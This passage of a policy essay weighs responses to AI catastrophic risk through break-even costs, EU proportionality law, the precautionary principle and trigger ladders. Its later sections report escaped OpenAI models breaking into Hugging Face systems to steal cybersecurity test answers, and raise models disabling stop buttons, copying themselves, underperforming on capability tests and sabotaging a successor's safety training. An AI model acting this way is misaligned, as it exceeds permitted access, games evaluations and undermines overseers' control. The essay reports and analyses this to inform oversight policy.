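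For the responses in between, the decision depends on how much weight each side's estimate deserves. If either the concerned group or the sceptical group is exactly right, and only one response can be chosen, the invented costs and efficacies give a best response for each level of confidence in the concerned group. Research is best for someone who gives that group a 1 to 3 percent chance of being right, licensing is best from 3 to 14 percent, and the pause is best above 14 percent. Someone who thinks the sceptics are probably right can therefore still have reason to choose the pause.

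Someone who considers the two groups equally likely to be right would choose the pause. Finding out for certain which group is right before choosing would be worth about $2.8 trillion to her, because it would give her a 50 percent chance of avoiding a pause that does $5.6 trillion more harm than good. A few months of discussion are unlikely to settle the question. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

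### Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on these estimates at all. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for AI.

- Past cases. Car insurers can look at accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these reveals whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
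- A reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the system is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
- Personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

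A good track record doesn't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other would score better. Exaggerating rare dangers is therefore almost impossible to detect, yet in the table a probability of 1 percent is enough to justify licensing, while one in a million justifies none of the four responses.

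They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, and some scoring rules penalise forecasters far more for dismissing a danger that turns out to be real than for exaggerating one that doesn't.

Besides their statistical argument, they hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they extend the argument to the rest of the calculation, writing that nobody can reliably measure the benefits a restriction forgoes and that restricting who can build powerful AI might even make a catastrophe more likely.

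They favour transparency rules, incident reporting and more research on AI risks, so they support versions of the two cheapest responses in the table. They object mainly to the other two. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the same institute published, they say a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

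The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have often had to act on dangers they couldn't measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He thinks the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that forecasters can estimate the risk in parts: the chance that AI surpasses people, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it then wipes them out. Each part has some precedent. For example, AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, and people have driven many less capable species extinct.

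Breaking the risk into parts makes a guess easier to criticise but doesn't make it precise. If each of the three probabilities could be from 20 to 60 percent, their product could be from 0.8 to 22 percent. Licensing would be justified at every point in that range, but the range is too wide to decide between licensing and a pause.

Tokson also suggests a maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, this rule doesn't work for the four responses, because a catastrophe remains possible under all of them. The worst outcome of a pause is a catastrophe after society has given up $6 trillion, so the rule would favour doing nothing. Tokson avoids this by asking whether regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but answering that requires judging how likely a catastrophe is and how well regulation would work.

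The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were safe. Its example is early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. One case in which the worriers were right proves little, and the essay also mentions a false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. It adds that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider speculative in the same way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, though this disagreement is small compared with the one about AI.

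Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and governments should look for policies that also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable view of government, but it is a moral claim that would still apply if the estimates were excellent. Someone who shared it could add a cost for restricting freedom. Setting that cost at $2 trillion for licensing would raise the required probability from 0.6 to 1.8 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could choose such a figure sensibly.

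Another commenter points out that even a perfect forecaster's estimate can mislead if it already assumes the response being considered. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, which lowers the chance of an impact. It would be absurd to cite that lower chance as a reason not to try. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because she expects governments to impose a pause. Her estimate is then lower than the risk without a pause, which is the baseline for deciding whether to impose one.

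### Whose losses and which risk

About 8.2 billion people could die in a global catastrophe. At $10 million per life, the loss is $82 quadrillion, 24 times the American figure. If the pause still costs the United States $6 trillion, counting this larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify it from 1.8 to 0.07 percent. The United States may choose to count foreign lives, but if other countries also have to pause, it should count the cost to their citizens too.

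People in poorer countries can also afford to pay less to reduce a risk of death. If both the cost of a pause and the value of a life were proportional to income, the worldwide cost and the worldwide loss would each be about four times the American figure, and the required probability would return to 1.8 percent.

The White House's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis let agencies count benefits to the whole world in some cases. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

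The probability must also be for the danger the response is meant to prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median estimate of 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10 percent for one caused by AI. Both estimates are conditional on rapid AI progress, so neither gives the overall risk.

### A checklist of errors

| Error | How to recognise it | Effect in the examples |
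|---|---|---|
| Comparing a response only with doing nothing | The comparison leaves out cheaper responses | The pause seems to beat licensing at 1.8% instead of 2.9% |
| Choosing by the ratio of benefits to costs | The cheapest response wins at every level of risk | Reporting beats the pause at a 10% risk, although the pause gains nearly $28 trillion more |
| Double-counting benefits | The separate claims add up to more than the whole package removes, or a side benefit both lowers the cost and raises the benefit | Research and a pause seem to remove 19% of the risk instead of 15% |
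| Assuming complete efficacy | The cost is set against the probability times the whole loss | The pause seems to need 0.18% instead of 1.8% |
| Setting national costs against global losses | The cost is for one country but the deaths are in the billions | The pause seems to need 0.07% instead of 1.8% |
| Mixing periods | The cost is per year but the risk runs to 2100 | Licensing that costs $100 billion a year for ten years seems to need 0.06% instead of 0.6% |
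| Using the wrong risk | The estimate covers other dangers, depends on an "if", or already assumes the response | A 15% risk from all causes stands in for a 10% risk from AI |

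## Testing a response for proportionality in law

Judges in the European Union and many other places ask whether a measure is proportionate, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it is worth its cost. A court can therefore uphold a response that fails a cost-benefit test, or strike down one that passes. The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, set out the proportionality test in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

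- Suitability: the measure must be capable of achieving its aim.
- Necessity: if several measures would achieve the aim, the government must choose the least burdensome.
- Balance: the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

A response is suitable if it reduces the risk by any amount. Reporting rules that remove 0.1 percent of the risk are suitable, and so is a $6 trillion pause that removes no more than that.

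The necessity step resembles a dominance test, so it rules out the understaffed licensing office that cost more than research and achieved less. But it doesn't require the incremental comparison that favoured licensing over the pause at a 2 percent risk. The result can depend on how the government words its aim. If the stated aim is to remove at least 10 percent of the risk, the pause still passes, because licensing removes only 5 percent. If the aim is just to reduce the risk, a company could argue that licensing does that with less burden.

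Balance is the closest of the three to a comparison of costs and benefits, but a court also considers who pays. A $1 billion loss could cost each American about $3 or ruin one company. The formula treats these outcomes as equal, but a judge protecting property rights might not.

### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have established how large it is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when EU officials should rely on it. They must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, any measure they take should be

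- proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen;
- free of arbitrary discrimination;
- consistent with measures in similar fields;
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting;
- open to review as the science develops;
- clear about who must produce the missing evidence.

The Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision and judges a measure against this "chosen level of protection". In the break-even calculation, the acceptable risk depends instead on what further safety would cost. Under the Commission's test, a government that chose a strict enough level could make a ban look like the only proportionate response. The Commission guards against this by saying that measures must not aim at zero risk, though it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

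It also calls for officials to give health more weight than economic considerations. Giving extra weight to lives lowers the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a measure, so the measure can be proportionate even if it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

None of this favours heavy measures, since the Commission counts funding research, warning the public and even doing nothing as possible responses. It also tells officials to take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible, which matters for AI because experts disagree so widely about the danger.

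The best-known international version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still reject a measure because it would achieve too little. Some later versions are stronger. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses one that calls for caution even when the measure is not cost-effective.

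As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a cost-effective measure isn't necessarily worth its cost. It is only the cheapest way to achieve a given result. The $6 trillion pause could be the cheapest way to remove 10 percent of the risk, but at a 0.1 percent risk its cost would still exceed its expected benefit by $5.7 trillion. Rio's wording therefore works like the necessity step but omits the balance step that follows.

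### Pfizer's antibiotic

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the only company in the world that made it, and the EU had allowed it for about 30 years. Virginiamycin belongs to a class of antibiotics that doctors also use, and officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed.

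Denmark and the EU's scientific committee disagreed about the evidence. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark had already banned the drug when the committee concluded in July 1998 that it posed no immediate risk to public health there. Danish officials then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the study added nothing new.

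Pfizer sued and lost. The court held that the Council didn't need conclusive proof, but could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council could also disagree with its scientific committee, as long as its reasons were of comparable scientific quality. The break-even formula sets no minimum standard of evidence. Under the formula, a 1 in 34,000 chance of catastrophe justifies the reporting rules in the earlier comparison even if the estimate is little better than a guess, whereas a judge would first want to see some evidence.

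On suitability, Pfizer argued that resistance came mainly from doctors overusing antibiotics. The Court of First Instance replied that better prescribing would complement the ban, not replace it. Industry groups argued that the ban would backfire, because farmers would need more antibiotics to treat sick animals. Sweden's 1986 ban on antibiotic growth promoters provided some evidence. Swedish farmers had serious problems with animal health for about three years, but their total use of antibiotics fell, and productivity eventually recovered except for a 2 percent loss in pig farming. The court acknowledged that Sweden's farms were less crowded than those of the big meat producers, where a ban might work less well, but it still didn't consider the ban manifestly unsuitable.

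Pfizer also complained that the EU kept importing meat from countries that allowed the drug. But imports equaled only 2.3 percent of the EU's own production, and most of the imported beef and pork came from countries that didn't allow antibiotics as growth promoters in cattle and pigs. The ban therefore had very high coverage, in the sense used for AI restrictions.

On necessity, Pfizer suggested waiting for research already under way, having vets monitor the drug's use, or withdrawing it gradually. The court answered that resistance is almost irreversible, so harm done in the meantime might last, and that Pfizer hadn't shown these alternatives would protect people. The United States and Australia had decided to investigate before acting, but the court thought different societies could accept different levels of risk.

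Pfizer lost sales, investments and jobs, and Spanish farming groups expected their pig and beef producers to lose about €30 million. The court gave more weight to health. It also noted that farmers could raise animals without the drug, that four other antibiotics remained legal, and that the Council had allowed a six-month transition and required a review by the end of 2000.

The court described cost-benefit analysis as a specific form of proportionality for decisions about managing risk, but it did not require a thorough analysis. It accepted Swedish and Dutch reports on the economic effects of a ban as sufficient, and would have ruled differently only if it had found a manifest error. No one had to estimate how many patients the ban would save. At €10 million a life, preventing three deaths would have been enough to offset the Spanish losses. The Council could perhaps have shown that the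 ban would prevent at least that many, but the judgment establishes only that the Council's choice was reasonable.

### The EU's rules for AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, it imposes duties to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and most other AI faces no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Developers must assess and reduce any "systemic risk" their models pose and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk.

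Druzin and colleagues write that the Act doesn't directly confront the risk of human extinction. That is a fair criticism of the Act's tiers, which sort AI mostly by how people use it. But its introductory text on systemic risk does mention problems of control and models that copy themselves.

The tiers impose heavier duties on riskier AI, but proportionality also requires that a heavier duty remove enough risk to justify its burden. For example, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button imposes little burden and is useful on an ordinary system, but it would do much less against an AI that could disable it, which is the case that matters most for catastrophe.

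The 2025 Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter says that the depth of a company's risk assessment, and the detail in its records, should be proportionate to the risk. It also invokes the precautionary principle for dangers that scientists can't yet assess fully. The proportionality standard is somewhat circular, since a company can't know how much assessment is proportionate until it has done some. Giving every large model a basic screening and studying the worrying ones in depth would mostly solve this.

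The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a reasonable use of proportionality, because a duty costs more and achieves less when it is unclear how to comply. The delay matters little for catastrophic risk, since the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

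A European pause on frontier training would be a much harder case than any of these rules. Its defenders could cite *Pfizer* to show that a government may act on incomplete evidence, impose heavy losses on a company and leave part of a problem for later. But the court treated the danger from imported meat as separate from the danger the ban removed, so banning the drug in Europe couldn't make foreign meat worse. AI development abroad could become more dangerous if the careful work stopped in Europe. Suppose Europe had 5 percent of frontier development and the same share of the risk, and a pause removed 30 percent of Europe's share. The pause would remove 1.5 percent of the total risk, and it would be harmful if it increased the risk from development elsewhere by more than that amount.

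Giving priority to health wouldn't settle whether a pause on AI is proportionate either. In *Pfizer*, the conflict was mostly between health and money. If AI would speed up cures, a pause would also put lives at risk, and judges would have to compare the two dangers.

### Steel's answer to the paralysis objection

A precautionary rule that forbids anything dangerous can also forbid the precaution itself. The philosopher Neil Manson illustrated this in 2002 with a deliberately far-fetched story in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions lead to economic collapse and then nuclear war. Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest versions of the principle are incoherent for this reason. The weak versions avoid the problem, but he writes in *Paralyzing Principle* (Regulation, 2002) that no reasonable person could object to them, so they are little help in settling an argument.

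In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel looks for a version of the principle that is neither trivial nor incoherent. One common suggestion is to ignore any danger below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel replies that when the precaution's own dangers meet that standard, the principle still both requires and forbids the precaution. He thinks proportionality is the solution, but that earlier writers left the idea too vague to work.

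His precautionary rules have three parts: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains, proportionality then adds two requirements. Consistency means that a rule recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions to more costly ones. (This makes sense only for precautions that protect people about equally well, since otherwise reporting rules would always beat a pause.)

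Steel uses climate policy as an example. He argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world GDP by 2050, which isn't a catastrophe. A rule against plausible catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

The same kind of rule for AI would again define catastrophe as at least 5 billion deaths, and evidence as a scientifically plausible way for it to happen.

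- Licensing passes the consistency test. It could be expensive, but it has no obvious way of killing billions of people.
- A treaty enforced by military strikes may fail, because attacking a nuclear power could plausibly start a war on that scale.
- A permanent ban fails if Bostrom's hopes for medicine are plausible. If AI could prevent all of the 62 million deaths that occur each year, a ban would pass 5 billion deaths after about 80 years. A one-year pause wouldn't come close.

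Steel's account clearly answers the paralysis objection, but it depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Manson, who reviewed the book, asks what would make an economic loss catastrophic and how anyone should compare it with a catastrophe for health. A ban that cost 3 percent of GDP would presumably pass and one that cost half of GDP might not, but the rule doesn't specify a cutoff. The break-even formula avoids this problem by treating cost as a matter of degree, but it requires a probability, while Steel's rule requires only a judgment that the danger is plausible enough.

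Manson's other objection is that Steel would count the same harm more than once. Steel wants caution to influence how scientists weigh evidence as well as how governments respond to it. If a forecaster doubles her estimate of AI risk out of caution, and officials then give the loss double weight for the same reason, the expected loss becomes four times as large. The officials may not know about the first doubling.

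### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin and colleagues go beyond saying that governments may act on an uncertain danger. They argue that governments must.

1. Precaution began in environmental law but has spread to public health and trade, so it is now a general principle of international law.
2. Many experts think AI could cause irreversible harm, which is enough for the principle to apply even though they disagree about the probability.
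3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. The threat needn't be immediate. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.
4. States therefore have to regulate AI, as they do other dangerous activities, with rules on matters such as licensing, security and supervision.

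The first step is the most disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle, and that no international court had settled the question. The third step also has gaps. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in its guidance on the right to life, but it was discussing the environment, and the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk". Extending these rules to AI is a reasonable legal argument, but no court has yet accepted it.

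They also suggest that nobody should put an AI product on the market until its possible harms, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood. This would effectively ban frontier models, since nobody understands them that well. It also goes further than existing law. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that the EU can sometimes make a producer prove that a product is safe, but only case by case and not for all products. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills.

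The law professor John McGinnis, whom they criticise, sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are substantial and certain while there is no consensus that the danger exists. He also objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle ignore the harm people suffer when regulation holds back a useful invention.

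That last point is right, which is why forgone benefits belong in the calculation. But a certain benefit isn't necessarily larger than an uncertain loss. In the earlier comparison, licensing has a certain cost of $1 trillion, yet at a 1 percent risk it still produces an average net gain of $700 billion. To reject it, McGinnis would need to show that the risk is below about 0.6 percent or that licensing wouldn't work, and a lack of consensus doesn't establish either. Waiting helps only if regulators learn enough in time to act.

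McGinnis's argument is also much stronger against a pause than against funding research or requiring incident reports, because those measures hold back few of AI's benefits. He relies on Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic risks with unknown probabilities. For these, Sunstein favours a large margin of safety and wants regulators to achieve it as cheaply as they can.

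Druzin and colleagues may be right that states have a duty to regulate AI, but they leave the form of regulation open, and human rights courts let states choose how to protect life. A government could therefore accept the duty, adopt reporting rules and modest supervision, and still agree with McGinnis about more expensive measures.

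## Tying responses to estimated risk levels

A government that adopts only modest rules today can still decide in advance what it will do if AI looks more dangerous later. It can attach each costlier response to a trigger, an observation or risk estimate that brings the response into force or lifts it. A series of responses with their triggers forms a ladder. Astronomers have used a ladder for asteroids since 1999. The American government used one for terrorism but abandoned it after nine years.

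### The Torino scale

The Torino scale, designed by the planetary scientist Richard Binzel, rates possible asteroid collisions in the next 100 years from 0 to 10. The rating depends on the probability of an impact and the energy it would release.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter |
| 1 | A routine discovery that is extremely unlikely to hit |
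| 2–4 | Worth astronomers' attention; at 3 and 4 the chance is at least 1% |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global destruction |

No asteroid has ever rated above 4, the level that Apophis held for four days in late 2004.

The scale is too coarse for deciding what to do. A 1 percent chance and a 90 percent chance of the same 50-megaton impact both rate 3, although the expected damage differs 90-fold. Two international groups therefore use separate thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks dangerous objects and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would try to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists three steps.

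| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| SMPAG starts planning a mission | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Governments plan for an impact on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

The two groups act at the same probability of impact but for different sizes of asteroid, because a 10-metre rock wouldn't justify launching a spacecraft. Planning on the ground starts at 10 percent, when astronomers can better identify which places are in danger. SMPAG describes the 1 percent threshold as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late, and none of these figures was derived from a break-even formula.

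### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, the probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 percent, and its rating rose to 3. IAWN then sent its first formal notification of a possible impact.

The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, so it was unclear whether it met SMPAG's size threshold. The group concluded that it was too early for immediate action, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. On 4 February the warning network agreed to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10 percent or fell below 1 percent, according to the minutes from IAWN (2025). It would also notify them if the probability was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April, because astronomers didn't expect at the time to see it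 again until about June 2028.

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent. It fell below 1 percent on 21 February and to 0.004 percent within days. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records the all-clear on 24 February.

It is normal for the estimated probability that an asteroid will hit Earth to rise and then suddenly fall. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region that includes Earth. As observations shrink the region, Earth takes up more of it and the probability rises. The probability falls once the region no longer includes Earth. But accurate estimates don't rise on average. An estimate of 1 percent should reach 10 percent at most one time in ten, because if it got there more often, 1 percent would have been too low.

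This ladder works partly because everyone relies on the same calculation. Three centres computed the orbit and investigated any differences between their results. New observations also arrived quickly, and everyone would know by a fixed date whether the impact had happened. The first steps, a notification and a meeting, cost almost nothing.

Even so, false alarms have caused trouble. Binzel complained that early warnings about very unlikely impacts had frightened people, and a NASA manager thought they had damaged the agency's credibility, because the public saw it predict an impact and then withdraw the prediction the next day. Astronomers therefore changed the scale's wording in 2005 to make clear that further observations usually eliminate the risk, as Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* explains. They renamed level 1 from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal".

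### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of a terrorist attack, from green (low) to red (severe). It published no criteria for the levels, so nobody outside the government could check whether the current one was right. It never used the bottom two levels, green and blue. By April 2011, aviation had been at orange and everything else at yellow for almost five years (The Washington Times, 2011).

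A task force reviewed the system in 2009. One co-chair, Fran Townsend, said that it worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services but gave the public little useful information. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) also records her saying that the alert level went up but there wasn't necessarily a system for lowering it. Officials had little to gain from lowering it, since they would take the blame if an attack followed. The other co-chair, William Webster, said the burden of proof should fall on those who wanted to keep an alert in place.

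Politics may have affected the level as well. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later alleged that senior officials had pressed him to raise it just before the 2004 presidential election, which he refused to do.

A permanent alert also loses its legal force. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected a city's attempt to use the yellow level to justify searching protesters with metal detectors. The country had been at yellow for more than two and a half years, so the judges didn't consider it an exceptional condition.

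Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, replaced the colour-coded alerts in April 2011. She said the old system "had no natural way to be reduced" when a threat passed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter*. The new alerts described a particular threat and expired after two weeks unless the department renewed them. The Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) adds that they would tell people how to protect themselves.

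### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have also planned escalating responses, but they tie them to what a model can do instead of an estimated probability of catastrophe. The idea had wide support early on. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal to link pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

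The companies have since weakened some of their promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, and now plans to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals. OpenAI still promises that if a model reaches its highest tier, "critical", it will stop development until it has better controls. But since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

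OpenAI's promise came into question in July 2026, when its escaped models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought this might have reached the critical tier, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did stop its researchers from using the unreleased model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, as reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

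Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its own plan for responding to each level of risk, though it may well have responded sensibly. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it, even though a pause would cost it money and help its competitors.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project wants the US government to take over these decisions. It proposes four ways to pace American companies, starting with the easiest to enforce.

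1. A temporary pause. Companies could, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training.
2. Minimum shares of compute. Companies would use at least 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would have to publish nearly all of that research, so they couldn't secretly use it to get ahead.
3. Older models for research. Companies could use AI to help develop new AI only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
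4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

The project would use either the second option or the third, but not both. The order depends on how much preparation each option needs, not on how dangerous AI has become. The pause comes first because it is simple, and would last only until the government could enforce something less crude.

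The AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if the government can run it well, because it rewards companies for reducing risk in any way they can. A company could meet the cap by using a safer but less efficient training method, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. A compute quota would not reward either measure.

A cap of 1 percent a month allows a lot of risk. A company that stays exactly at the cap has a 99 percent chance of getting through each month without a catastrophe, so its risk over a year is

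1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4 percent

If three companies did this and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be 30 percent a year. The project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month works out to an hourly risk about 14,000 times that limit.

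The figure is an example of what the project thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. It is based on the project's illustrative target of cutting the risk over 18 months from 75 to about 40 percent. Three companies, each at 1 percent a month for 18 months, create a combined risk of 42 percent, close to that target. But if the rules stretched the period to 30 months, the same cap would allow 60 percent. Gan found a similar problem when he tested a risk ceiling. Giving each company an allowance of 16 percent for the whole period instead would hold the combined risk to about 41 percent however long development took.

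The cap also differs from a required probability. If a catastrophe would cost $3,400 trillion, as in the earlier comparison, a company at the cap creates an expected loss of $34 trillion every month, more than the United States produces in a year. Halting that company for a month would be worth almost any cost if it eliminated the month's risk, but a halt might only postpone the risk. A government that adopted the 1 percent cap would therefore be doing so because it thought a stricter limit was unachievable, not because the risk was worth taking.

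### Agreement on tools but not on triggers

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees in July 2026, asked for the means to slow AI development without specifying when to use them. The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to more than 1,300, and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. According to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

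The signatories stated that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could agree with that, and so could someone who puts it at 50 percent. Soares, who wants a global ban, complains that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security breaches or to machines replacing humanity. Zvi thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and worth it, because it allowed more people to sign. But it also makes the statement weak evidence of what trigger for a slowdown the signatories would accept.

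The think tank IFP suggests that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds that would trigger a response. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. This would lose fewer benefits than leaving the chips idle, because the resources would still be put to good use.

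IFP hopes concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about AI to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up its own development much can accept a rule that applies only if it does, since she expects the rule never to take effect. IFP doesn't propose specific thresholds, and people may disagree about whether AI has crossed one. Anthropic's measurements suggest that AI abilities began to improve faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

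### Probability or capability as the trigger

A government can measure a model's abilities more easily than it can estimate the probability of catastrophe. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, partly by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. A trigger based on capability also doesn't account for better safeguards, so it could halt a model that had become much safer.

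An observation's usefulness as a trigger depends on how much more likely it would be if a catastrophe were coming than if one were not. If it would be four times as likely, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should raise her estimate to 17 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptical group would go from 0.12 to 0.48 percent and the concerned group from 20 to 50 percent, so they would still disagree about most responses. In the earlier comparison, the probability of catastrophe had to be at least 1.9 percent to justify adding a pause to the three cheaper responses. To bring the sceptics to that level, the observation would have to be 16 times as likely.

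A high score on a programming test is unlikely to meet that standard, because AI will probably become good at programming whether or not it is dangerous. Catching a model sabotaging its successor's safety training would be much stronger evidence. But a clever model might hide the sabotage, so a ladder that required such evidence might never trigger a response. A sensible compromise is to use capability triggers for steps with small downsides, such as more inspections, and to require a risk estimate for steps with large ones.

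### Who makes the estimate

The AI Futures Project would give several outside organisations the same access as a company's employees and take a weighted average of their risk estimates, using the same weights for every company. The method of combining estimates could matter as much as the cap. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01, 0.1 and 5 percent, the equally weighted average is 1.7 percent, above the 1 percent cap, while the median is 0.1 percent. Averaging suits the break-even formula, but it lets one assessor trigger the response alone.

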